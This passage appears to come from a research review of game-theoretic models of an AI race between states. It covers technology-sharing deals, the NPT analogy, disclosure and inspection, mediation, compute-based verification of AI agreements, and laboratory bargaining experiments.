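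Whether a large gap prevents a race depends on α, the value of ordinary AI advances. With the other numbers unchanged, if α were below about 0.33, a laggard with no hope of winning would give up research even without a deal. If α were between 0.33 and 0.5, a distant laggard would do research, but the leader would share technology in exchange for its stopping, because sharing would harm the leader less than the laggard's accidents. A large enough gap therefore prevents a race in both ranges. Above 0.5, the leader no longer gains from sharing with a distant laggard, so a deal requires a medium-sized gap. If α were 1.5, the leader would not share at any gap.

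Higher stakes can make a deal possible because the leader also suffers κ if it loses. When Stafford and Trager lower κ from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it has too little to fear from being overtaken.

However, higher stakes also make a close laggard more eager to race. If κ rises to 8, the same calculation gives a deal only at a gap of 3, and if it rises to 16, only at 4 or 5. Two states with a working deal at a gap of 2 could therefore lose it if they came to believe that transformative AI mattered more than they had thought.

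### When the laggard can do research in secret

In one extension of the model, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard can then keep receiving technology while it tries to catch up. It cannot use its secret discoveries without revealing them, and any failure it causes will also expose its research and end the deal.

Stafford and Trager find numerically that the laggard sometimes gains by cheating, and a leader that foresees this never starts to share. In other cases the deal holds even though the leader cannot monitor the laggard at all. This can happen when transformative AI is probably many periods away, or when failures are very likely or harmful, because cheating would then mean a long period of research and risk for a small chance of winning.

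In the paper's own example, the sharing deal looks fragile when research can be hidden. Suppose the laggard is 2 steps behind and tries one period of secret research, which loses it 1.25 points on average, including its share of the damage from its own failures. It has a 24 percent chance of making a discovery while the leader makes none, which would leave it only 1 step behind and able to gain about 12.4 points by racing openly. The attempt is therefore worth about 3 points, more than the loss. By this rough calculation, the deal could survive only if each period of secret research had at least a 40 percent chance of causing a failure that revealed it.

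Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would probably be visible because it requires hiring people and acquiring resources. They also suggest that the chance to cheat a little might help by persuading a reluctant laggard to sign. The visibility argument is stronger for data centres than for algorithms, which Brundage pointed out are much harder for a rival to estimate.

A rival may also discover cheating only after a delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, each firm is supposed to advance only as fast as safety research does. If safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed and a firm's internal progress stays hidden for six months, a cheater can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts.

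When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain restraint, however short the delay. At intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is below a certain limit. At high risk, it can last with any delay, because racing ahead is too dangerous to be worthwhile even for an unobserved firm. In both this model and the sharing model, cooperation best survives poor monitoring when an accident would hurt the cheater badly.

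### When the leader can hide its discoveries

In the other extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so it cannot insist on receiving one step for every discovery. Instead, the leader promises to hand over one step every K periods, and the deal ends if the leader misses a transfer.

An honest leader can miss a transfer through bad luck. If the leader goes long enough without a discovery, the laggard catches up and the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating, so the race begins. Suppose the leader in the example starts two steps ahead and owes one step every three periods. It can always make the first two transfers, but it has about a 1 percent chance of making no discoveries in nine periods and missing the third.

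The leader's good luck may be the bigger problem in this example. About a third of the time, the leader makes at least two discoveries in the first three periods, which would leave it 3 or more steps ahead even after a transfer. In the original model, the leader stops sharing at that distance. A fixed schedule keeps the gap steady only on average, so it suits cases where the deal works over a wide range of gaps.

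Stafford and Trager find that scheduled sharing can still work if discoveries are neither too frequent nor too rare, and if each one brings a moderate benefit and is unlikely to produce transformative AI. They call both extensions strong tests because one state has no monitoring at all. But in each extension the other state can still see everything it needs to, and neither covers the case where both rivals hide their research.

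### Paying in money instead

The leader could also pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager find that cash works in some cases where sharing technology does not. With cash, the laggard also falls further behind as the leader advances than it would with sharing, so an unexpected event is less likely to tempt it back into the race.

That same advantage can destroy the deal. Once the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without payments, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can anticipate this and will start racing shortly before the payments would stop. The leader, expecting that, stops paying earlier still, which gives the laggard a reason to race even sooner. Both sides can repeat this reasoning back to the first payment, so the deal never starts. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race.

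Sharing technology avoids the problem because each transfer keeps the laggard close enough to the leader to make a credible threat to race. Sharing therefore has the clearest advantage over cash when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. If discoveries come slowly, the cash deal may hold, because even a laggard near the point where payments would end can expect to receive them for a long time.

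Stafford and Trager mention that the leader could let the laggard use its AI remotely without revealing how it works. They do not model this, but remote access would probably work more like cash than like shared technology. The laggard would learn little that helped it race, and the leader could switch off the laggard's access.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were promised help with civilian nuclear technology. Civilian nuclear technology corresponds to ordinary AI in the model, and nuclear weapons correspond to transformative AI.

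By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Many other states objected to a permanent division between countries that had the bomb and countries that did not, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building one within a decade. The superpowers began to revise the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968 with new provisions on civilian technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, in which the superpowers were willing to make concessions because some states were close to building a bomb, and most states were still far enough from one to accept.

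How much the superpowers really offered is disputed. Article IV, as printed in the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) *Text of the Treaty*, commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. But New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* notes that several governments' proposals for specific duties to share failed, and that the final wording was ambiguous.

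Stafford and Trager cite a dissenting historian, Dane Swango, who denies that the treaty traded civilian technology for restraint. Swango argues that Washington had not committed to helping states that gave up the bomb, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015) discuss this and other recent research in *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. Eliza Gheorghe finds Swango's case compelling and agrees that Article IV was not much of a concession, because the United States continued its earlier aid policy. Francis Gavin doubts that either superpower took its duties under the article very seriously, and notes that they also used threats of sanctions and promises of military protection.

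Stafford and Trager reply that the states that had to give up nuclear weapons would not have been won over without the promise of civilian help. Swango's own account supports them on this point, since it describes non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies demanding something in return for joining. The two sides disagree mainly about what the US government intended.

The model depends more on whether a state would lose the help if it did not cooperate. If the United States also helped states outside the treaty, the treaty initially lacked the threat that enforces the deal in the model. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) finds that most major suppliers began to require recipients to join nonproliferation agreements after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, and that the offer of technology then persuaded states to join. The treaty seems to have come closer to the model several years after it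 was signed.

Sharing also had a drawback. Kroenig (2009) finds in *Importing the Bomb* that transfers of sensitive nuclear technology were an important cause of proliferation. In the model, the laggard's ability to resume racing deters the leader from cheating, but it also makes it easier for the laggard to break the deal.

The NPT also provides little evidence about rivals with hidden capabilities, because international inspectors checked the states that had renounced the bomb and the leaders had already won the nuclear race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit further spread. It also describes Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing complex technologies required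 close cooperation and a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, a transfer reveals nothing beyond the technology itself.

### When the states disagree about the gap

The extensions hide research and discoveries, but both states still begin with the correct gap. Stafford and Trager do not examine what happens if they start with different estimates, so what follows is an inference from their example. Suppose each state trusts its own estimate. The leader keeps sharing if it thinks the gap is 2 or less, and the laggard holds back if it thinks the gap is 2 or more. If they disagree by one step, there are four cases in which at least one of them thinks the gap is 2:

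| Leader's estimate | Laggard's estimate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | The deal holds |
| 2 | 3 | The deal holds |
| 2 | 1 | The laggard races |
| 3 | 2 | The leader stops sharing |

The deal fails when each state rates its own position higher than its rival does. When each rates its own position lower than its rival does, the deal can hold even if the true gap would rule it out. One case is less secure than the table suggests. A laggard that thinks the gap is 3 may race because it expects the leader to stop sharing, unless the leader shares first. The leader has less need to guess, because it can first see whether the laggard has held back from racing and then decide whether to share.

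A state could easily make a one-step error. In the example, transformative AI is 25 periods away on average if only the leader does research. If that represented five years, one step would be about six months of the leader's work. This conversion is rough and implies that states discount the future by more than 20 percent a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of AI restraint between a leader and a follower, starts the follower six months behind. It distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's level from how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. Two governments that agreed on all the facts could still have estimates of the lead that differed by several months if they used different measures.

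In the example, most of the damage from a mistake falls on the state that did not make it. Suppose the true gap is 2. If the laggard thinks it is 1 and races, it loses 2.2 points compared with the deal, while the leader loses 12.3. If the leader thinks the gap is 3 and keeps its next discovery, it loses 0.8, while the laggard loses 14. Each state therefore has more reason to correct its rival's estimate than to check its own.

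Simply announcing the true gap would again be cheap talk. A leader only 1 step ahead would like the laggard to believe the gap was 2, because the laggard would then accept the deal. A laggard 3 steps behind would like to appear only 2 behind, so that the leader would keep sharing. If a deal depends on either mistake, revealing the true gap would end it.

Sharing technology can be evidence of strength. Jansen (2026), in *Share to Scare*, models competing firms that can share technology without patent protection. Sharing helps a weaker competitor catch up, but also shows that the sharing firm is stronger than the competitor had expected. A firm has the most incentive to share unilaterally when the technology is of intermediate quality.

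The same tactic would be awkward for a leader that is 2 steps ahead when the laggard thinks the gap is 1. Sharing a discovery might correct the laggard's estimate, but it would also reduce the gap to 1, and the laggard prefers to race at that gap. The leader would have to wait until it had made another discovery, or find a way to prove its lead without reducing it.

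## Models of disclosure, inspection and mediation

Two governments that disagree about the gap in their AI capabilities could try to resolve the dispute with evidence. A laggard that falsely claims to be close to transformative AI cannot demonstrate a system it does not have. But inspectors usually learn more than the disputed fact, and the state that sent them can use the extra information to bargain harder or plan an attack. Whether a deal holds can therefore depend on who sees the evidence and what commitments that party made before seeing it.

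### What silence gives away

If states can show evidence freely, they may end up revealing almost everything. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of laggard, which would get 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of the prize if the leader could tell them apart. It can't, so it gives every silent laggard the average, 0.25. The two strongest kinds do better by proving their position. The average for those still silent then falls to 0.15, so the kind worth 0.2 comes forward too, and the leader can infer that any laggard still silent is the weakest kind. Economists call this unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, trace the result to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

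In the close/far example, a close laggard facing a single final offer gains no more from proof than from a costly signal. If the two states instead split what they save by avoiding conflict, the close laggard has a clear reason to prove its position, because it then gets 0.5 rather than the 0.4 it would get from fighting.

Unravelling can fail if the other side is unsure whether a silent state could have proved anything. That seems likely with AI, since there is no agreed test of how close a state is. Giving the means of proof to only some states can be worse than giving it to none. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the laggard is close. If no laggard can prove its position, the leader offers 0.4, because 70 percent is above the 60 percent threshold calculated earlier, and there is no conflict. Now suppose half of all close laggards can prove their position, and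 do. Among the silent laggards, the chance of being close falls to 54 percent, so the leader offers them only 0.1. The close laggards that had no means of proof refuse, and 35 percent of all negotiations end in conflict.

A state can also suffer from its own ability to disclose. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, describe a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker does not know which, but an AI adviser does, and it can publicly prove the answer whenever that would help the defender. The payoffs, with the defender's first, are:

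| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Attack heavily | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Attack lightly | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Hold off | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the adviser, the attacker expects 0.5 from a heavy attack, 1.5 from a light one and 1 from holding off, so it chooses the light attack and the defender gets 2. With the adviser, a strong defender always has its strength proved, because the attacker then holds off and the defender gets 3. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and attacks heavily. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

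The defender would be better off if the adviser could commit to disclosing nothing, but an adviser to a strong defender would always want to break that commitment. A government that could prove its own strength would face the same problem even without an AI adviser. States that develop ways to prove their capability may therefore no longer be able to stay silent safely.

Disclosure can turn out better than this. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases in which the party receiving the evidence, if fully informed, would leave the other with the least it would accept, much as the leader does in the close/far example. In these cases, the informed party can do practically as well as if it had committed in advance to a rule about what to reveal. But the same game also has equilibria in which the informed party does worse than if it had no evidence to show, so the effect of giving a state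 a way to prove what it knows is hard to predict.

### When the proof contains secrets

So far the evidence has revealed only the laggard's type. Suppose instead that a close laggard can prove its position only by letting inspectors into its laboratories, and that what they learn cuts its chance of winning a conflict from 0.5 to 0.3. Fighting would then be worth only 0.2 to the laggard, so the leader would offer 0.2 after seeing the evidence. A close laggard foresees this and stays silent. If the leader is then confident enough that the laggard is far behind to make the low offer of 0.1, the close laggard refuses and fights, because fighting without having been inspected is worth 0.4 to it.

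Both states could do better if the leader promised 0.45 to any laggard that proves it is close and offered 0.1 to the rest. If each type is equally likely, the leader would average 0.725 instead of 0.65, a close laggard would get 0.45 instead of 0.4, and there would be no conflict. But once the inspectors have reported, the leader can offer a close laggard 0.2 and keep 0.8, instead of the 0.55 it would keep under its promise. Inspection therefore replaces the private-information problem with a commitment problem, which only a penalty of at least 0.25 for breaking the promise would solve.

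A laggard might accept some exposure even without a promise. If the states split the gains from peace equally, a laggard that would win a conflict with probability 0.5 gets 0.5, and one that would win with probability 0.45 gets 0.45. A close laggard with a 0.5 chance of winning would expect only 0.4 from conflict, after losses of 0.1, so it would disclose as long as inspection left its chance of winning above 0.4. States that expect to suffer badly in a conflict should therefore tolerate more intrusive inspection, at least from a rival that shares the gains.

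### Disclosing on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton study a closely related case, in which one country has a hidden weak point as well as hidden strength. Inspectors who assess its army would also find the weak point, which their government could then attack. The country therefore refuses inspection, and war can follow even though the country could have proved its strength at any time.

Their remedy lets each player commit to disclosing its information only if the other has committed to a fair deal. Each player submits a device, such as a computer program, that examines the other player's device and then determines what to reveal and how to act. If both devices are the agreed ones, they exchange information and carry out the deal. If one player submits something else, the other's device reveals nothing to it and switches to a punishment. In the close/far example, the laggard's device would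 prove that the laggard was close only if the leader's device was bound to offer 0.45 in return.

They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. Unverified claims cannot achieve as much, because they can guarantee peace only if close and far laggards get the same settlement on average, as Fey and Ramsay found. If the devices check each type, they can give a close laggard more without tempting a far one to lie.

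The assumptions are very demanding, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say no present human institution or AI system meets them. A player must be able to show that the device it submitted really controls its behaviour, without revealing its secrets, which may be readable from the same code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both sides' AI agents in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code and report only what the devices decide. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

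Two programs that each wait to see what the other will do could also go on checking forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. They doubt that independently trained AI agents would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had worked together. Rival states would therefore have to coordinate on the technology before they trusted each other.

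*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) mentions research by Lin and colleagues in which the parties bargain over what to reveal. It also reports a finding that letting agents simulate each other can help when distrust is the only obstacle, but can do harm by making new threats possible. *Conditional Recall* (2025) considers AI agents that examine information, use it once and then verifiably forget it, for example inside a secure chip. Such an agent could inspect a laggard's laboratory, report only that the laggard was close and forget the rest. The laggard's chance of winning would stay at 0.5, and the leader would have no new secrets to exploit.

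That solution limits what the leader learns, and the alternative is to limit what it can do afterwards. This becomes harder if transformative AI may soon make the leader impossible to punish. *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for a leader to threaten a rival's survival later. It adds that a promise might not have to last forever, because a rival that expected to catch up eventually would need reassurance only until then.

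### A mediator who keeps secrets

States that will not let each other inspect their laboratories may still be willing to talk privately to a mediator. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) ask how much a mediator could achieve without the power to enforce a settlement or any way to check what the states say.

In their model, both states have a hidden type. To adapt the close/far example, suppose each of two rivals is close to transformative AI with probability 0.6 and far from it otherwise. If two states of the same type fight, each gets 0.4. If a close state fights a far one, the close state gets 0.7 and the far one 0.1. A close state therefore expects 0.52 from fighting, so an equal split would not satisfy it.

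The mediator meets each state alone, asks for its type and then makes a proposal that either state can refuse. With these numbers, the formulas in Hörner and colleagues give the following plan:

| What the states report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both far | Proposes an equal split |
| One close, one far | Proposes 0.7 for the close state two times in three, and an equal split otherwise |
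| Both close | Proposes an equal split four times in nine, and otherwise gives up, after which they fight |

The plan works because the mediator sometimes hides a far state's weakness. A close state that knew its rival was far would refuse anything below 0.7. But when the mediator proposes an equal split, a close state cannot tell whether its rival is far or also close. The chance that the rival is far is one in three, so fighting would bring the close state 0.5 on average, which is no better than accepting the proposal.

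This also makes honesty safer for a far state, because its rival may never learn that it is far. It has less reason to pretend to be close, so the mediator can deter lying while breaking off fewer talks, and conflict breaks out 20 percent of the time. If the states announced their types to each other instead, a close state would always insist on 0.7 from a far one, and far states would be more tempted to lie. To deter this, talks between two states that both claimed to be close would have to fail five times in six, and conflict would break out 30 percent of the time.

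An arbitrator who could impose settlements would do no better than 20 percent. Hörner and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, a mediator who manages information well keeps the peace exactly as often as an arbitrator who can enforce decisions. This is encouraging for rival great powers, because nobody can enforce a settlement on them.

The mediator must keep secrets and be willing to give up. Giving up is hard to promise, since a mediator who wants peace will be tempted to try again when two close states are about to fight. If the states expect that, lying becomes safer, and Hörner and colleagues warn that mediation may then be no better than direct talks. They also assume an unbiased mediator with no information of its own, and they compare mediation only with simple forms of direct talks. Laboratory experiments could test whether real negotiators would follow such a delicate scheme.

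Mediation helps here because the states are hiding their strength. Fey and Ramsay found that private meetings with a mediator had no advantage over direct talks when states were hiding only their costs of fighting. Hidden AI capability is closer to hidden strength, since it affects how both sides would fare in a conflict.

A mediator of this kind needs only one fact from each state and no laboratory inspections. But because the mediator cannot check the answers, some negotiations have to end in conflict to keep the states honest. If both states could prove their types without revealing anything else, the mediator could propose 0.7 to a close state facing a far one and an equal split in every other case, and neither state would have a reason to fight.

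### Enough transparency, but not too much

Even after disclosure during negotiations, the parties to a deal that restrains future work have to keep checking that neither is cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm and a rival that might monitor it. For a deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state prefers to comply, but it must not reveal so much that the rival would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned.

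A simplified example shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a laggard gains 30 points from a secret project if it escapes detection and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. It will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 60 percent. Suppose the deal is worth 10 points more to the leader than conflict, but each 10 percentage points in the chance of detection gives the leader knowledge worth 1.5 points in a conflict. The leader will keep the deal only if the chance of detection is below about 67 percent. Any inspection regime with a chance of detection between 60 and about 67 percent will therefore satisfy both states. If each 10 percentage points gave the leader knowledge worth 2 points instead, the upper limit would fall to 50 percent and no regime would work.

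In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would see cheating as soon as it began and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. They conclude that hidden arming alone cannot explain a failure to agree, and that the monitoring state must also be unable to promise that it won't exploit what it sees. In the earlier example of a secret AI project, the laggard welcomed inspectors because they could learn only whether the project existed.

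How much an inspection reveals depends partly on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the fuel of nuclear weapons, with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants. To check the ban on bomb-making, they would have to visit many military bases, because the work is small in scale, quick and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Secretive governments also have more to lose from the same inspection than open ones. Identical inspection rules for the United States and China might therefore harm one more than the other.

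### Why AI may be in the dead zone

Vaynman has since argued that AI cannot meet these requirements. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects the chances of controlling it. The chances depend mostly on how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into the rest of the economy and armed forces. Missile silos are easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, whereas a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets.

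A chapter in Kreps and colleagues places AI in an arms control "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and are mixed together almost everywhere. It therefore rejects proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. States could tolerate nuclear inspectors because a visit to a power plant revealed little about their conventional forces. To check a general-purpose AI model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and its owner's plans for it.

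One proposal is for a cartel of leading AI states and companies that would make military AI recognisable. Members might have to put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware, develop them on separate networks and make their decisions easier for people to interpret. States outside the cartel would have to follow the same standards to buy advanced military AI from its members. Companies might join because membership would open valuable markets and bring government help with the cost of compliance.

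They support the idea with the history of rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union at first deployed military missiles and space launchers in the same ways. By the 1970s, both countries had moved their missiles into remote underground silos for protection, while they kept space launchers above ground and designed them to carry large payloads. These choices made the two uses easy to tell apart, although neither country had made them for that reason.

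The cartel would do little about the private information that matters most in the bargaining and race models, because a watermark showing that a drone uses military AI does not reveal how close the drone's owner is to transformative AI. Vaynman and Volpe also write that the cartel would work only if no member could keep a secret advantage for long, cheating brought only a limited benefit, and the first state to reach artificial general intelligence could not gain a massive pre-emptive advantage. Under those conditions, states would also have much less reason to attack preventively or race recklessly. The proposal is best suited to a world in which transformative AI arrives gradually and spreads fast.

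### Checking without seeing

The dead-zone argument depends on the assumption that a rival has to look at a model to check it. Researchers who work on confidential verification dispute this. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) applies the idea to formal verification, so that a developer can prove that a system meets a specification without disclosing the system's design. The proof stays tiny however large the system is, but the work of producing it grows with the square of the number of states the system can be in. This seems to rule out large neural networks for now.

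Methods for large AI projects rely more on watching the hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier would have to establish that a state's declared work was what it claimed, and that there was no large undeclared work elsewhere. They describe six largely independent ways to do this:

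- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's use of power
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence gathering

In a scheme that uses power sensors, for instance, a developer would declare what its chips had been doing. A small computing cluster that both sides had secured would repeat parts of that work to check whether the results matched. The verifier would then compare the total declared work with the power the data centre had used. Any large difference would suggest that the chips had also done undeclared work. Models, data and code would stay confidential, so the rival would learn only whether the declaration was true.

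Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, and they think each of the six methods could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance. However, many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods today. Whistleblowing and interviews could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The research weakens the claim that confidential inspection of AI is impossible in principle, but it does not give governments a system they could rely on now.

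Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, accepts that monitoring computing power is promising, but doubts that better technology will steadily make agreement easier. AI that helps a monitor detect cheating can also extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance records. Successive reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store those reports and analyse them years later with better systems. A state that fears this will provide less data, which leaves the other side less certain and more likely to demand access.

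Technology also cannot determine how much certainty is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number followed directly from what instruments could detect. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

To slow this cycle, Daley proposes that monitoring systems separate information about compliance from all other information, and that the inspected state be able to audit what the other side collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would withstand a hostile state. In the close/far example, the approach would succeed if the leader learned the laggard's type while the laggard's chance of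 winning stayed at or near 0.5.

### Which facts a state could prove

A system that gave away no secrets would still be useful only if it proved the right fact. The facts that rivals want to know differ greatly in how well anyone could check them:

| Fact | How a rival might check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in declared projects | Chip records, intercepted data or power readings | How much the developer achieved with it |
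| Absence of a large hidden project | An account of every known data centre, with intelligence and whistleblowers to find others | Small projects and more efficient methods |
| Results of an agreed test | Running the test on the declared model inside secure hardware | Whether the test measures the ability that matters |
| Nearness to transformative AI | No direct method | The developers do not know this themselves |

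A test alone cannot prove that a state's AI is weak, but combining it with the other checks could help. If a verifier could account for nearly all of a state's AI chips, the state could hardly have trained a much larger model in secret, which would put a rough maximum on its capability. A state that was far behind could then prove it, and in the race models this would allow a leader to be careful.

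The maximum would be rough because better algorithms can produce a stronger system from a training run that stays within an agreed limit. Daley adds that some systems gain new abilities by doing more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run. A state that monitored a rival's computing power would therefore have warning of the rival's possible progress, but the parties would have to keep revising what they measured.

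In the bargaining example, a rough range might be enough to stop the leader from gambling on a low offer. The sharing deal needs far more precision, because a one-step error in the gap can destroy it. In the preventive strike example, moderately reliable evidence led to the most attacks. The same compute records could therefore help two states divide the gains from AI but be dangerous in a crisis.

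The timing of disclosure and monitoring also matters. A laggard with secrets to protect should disclose only after the leader has bound itself to a deal, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's scheme. Monitoring has to produce results while a project is still under way, because a state can't prevent a forbidden training run after its rival has finished it and copied the model. But an early warning gives the laggard time to strike, and Daley concedes that a leader expecting a lasting advantage would have no incentive to provide one.

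## Laboratory bargaining experiments and wargames

The models in the preceding sections predict what states would do if they weighed every option correctly and expected their rivals to do the same. Laboratory experiments and wargames show what people do in simplified versions of the same situations. Some of the models' predictions about lying and bluffing hold up fairly well, but their predictions about how often people reach a deal are less accurate. In two of the experiments below, players failed to agree far more often than the most peaceful equilibrium implied.

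### Secrecy when power is shifting

Fearon's theory gives two main reasons why rational states might fight: private information and commitment problems. Historians can rarely tell which of them mattered in a real crisis, because states always hide something and historians cannot list everything each side kept secret. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested the two separately with a laboratory bargaining game in which players could settle or fight. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, while private information made no significant difference.

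Quek tested private information while power was shifting between the players. If the shift had already led many pairs to fight, fewer pairs were left for secrecy to push into fighting. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about rivals whose relative strength is stable, as in the close/far example, where secrecy was the only obstacle to a deal. But most fears about transformative AI involve a large shift in power as well as secrecy, so Quek's setting may be the more relevant one. The result fits Powell's view that commitment problems are the main cause of bargaining breakdown.

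*Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013) reports a wider set of experiments on enforcement and signalling. Three ways of enforcing agreements all reduced conflict. Signals were less dependable. Two kinds had the expected effects, but when players could pay an unrecoverable cost to back up a threat, senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts and receivers did not. A government that spends heavily to show its resolve may therefore fail to convince its rival, even if its reasoning is correct.

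### Telling the truth to a mediator

Hörner and colleagues showed in theory that a mediator with no power and no information of its own can prevent some conflicts by keeping each side's secrets. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this with 144 people, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and participants earned $28 on average, including $10 for turning up.

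In each round, two players bargained over how to divide 100 points. If they failed to agree, 30 points were lost. Two players of equal strength then shared the remaining 70, while a strong player facing a weak one took all 70. Each player knew only their own strength. The chance of a player being strong was one in two in half of the sessions and one in three in the others. Players met a new random partner every round.

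Everyone played under several arrangements. In one, the players sent each other a message ("strong", "weak" or silence) and then made demands. In another, they sent the message privately to a computer, which proposed a division that either player could reject. The computer followed the best plan from the theory, which the experimenters kept on a screen for everyone to see. In a third, the participants took turns as mediator. The mediator could propose a 70–30 split either way, propose an equal split, or give up, but had no set plan.

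When half the players were strong, the computer always proposed an equal split to two players who reported being weak. If one reported being strong and the other weak, it proposed 70–30 five times in eight and an equal split otherwise. If both reported being strong, it proposed an equal split half the time and otherwise gave up, which meant conflict. If everyone had told the truth and accepted every proposal, 87.5 percent of pairs would have made peace. The results were:

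| | Direct messages | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory for the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it (half of players strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Weak players who admitted it (one-third strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Pairs that made peace (half strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Pairs that made peace (one-third strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

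Confidentiality made weak players about twice as willing to admit their weakness, as the theory predicts. But peace was no more common with the computer mediator than with direct messages, and it was somewhat less common with human mediators, who had not committed to any plan.

One reason is that many weak players still claimed to be strong, which made the computer give up more often. Strong players also turned down many of its proposals. In the sessions where half the players were strong, those who had truthfully reported their strength rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

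The plan is fragile because, even when everyone is honest, a strong player who is offered an equal split does equally well on average by accepting or fighting. Accepting brings 50 points. Fighting brings 35 if the opponent is also strong, which has a four in seven chance, and 70 if the opponent is weak, which has a three in seven chance, so it also averages 50. If one weak player in ten lies, the chance that the opponent is weak rises from 42.9 to 43.7 percent, and fighting becomes better by about 0.3 points on average.

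That tiny difference can make the arrangement fail. Once strong players expect each other to reject equal splits, accepting one no longer avoids a fight with a strong opponent and only gives away points to a weak one. All strong players should then reject, and if they did, only about 56 percent of pairs would make peace, even if every message were true. Casella and colleagues prove that any amount of lying has this effect when the best plan depends on hiding the opponent's strength and players care only about their average payoff.

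The participants were more peaceful than this second calculation implies, given how much they lied. Strong players accepted nearly 60 percent of equal splits, when by this reasoning they should have accepted none. Dislike of risk doesn't seem to explain this, because the players who were most cautious in an earlier part of the session were, if anything, less likely to accept. Casella and colleagues think a better explanation is that mistakes cost each player little. Of the 72 people in these sessions, only five always behaved as the most peaceful equilibrium requires.

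A mediator could use a plan that is less vulnerable to lies. If it openly proposed a 70–30 split to every pair of one strong and one weak player, and an equal split to one in five pairs of strong players, theory predicts 80 percent peace, and a few lies would not make strong players reject everything. But in the sessions where one-third of players were strong, the computer was following a plan without hidden information, and the rate of peace still fell 32 percentage points short of the prediction. Some strong players in those sessions pretended to be weak and then rejected what they were offered, which gave them the same payoff as honesty but produced more conflict. Casella and colleagues suggest that these players may have preferred to decide for themselves whether to fight. Governments would probably have an even stronger preference for making that decision themselves.

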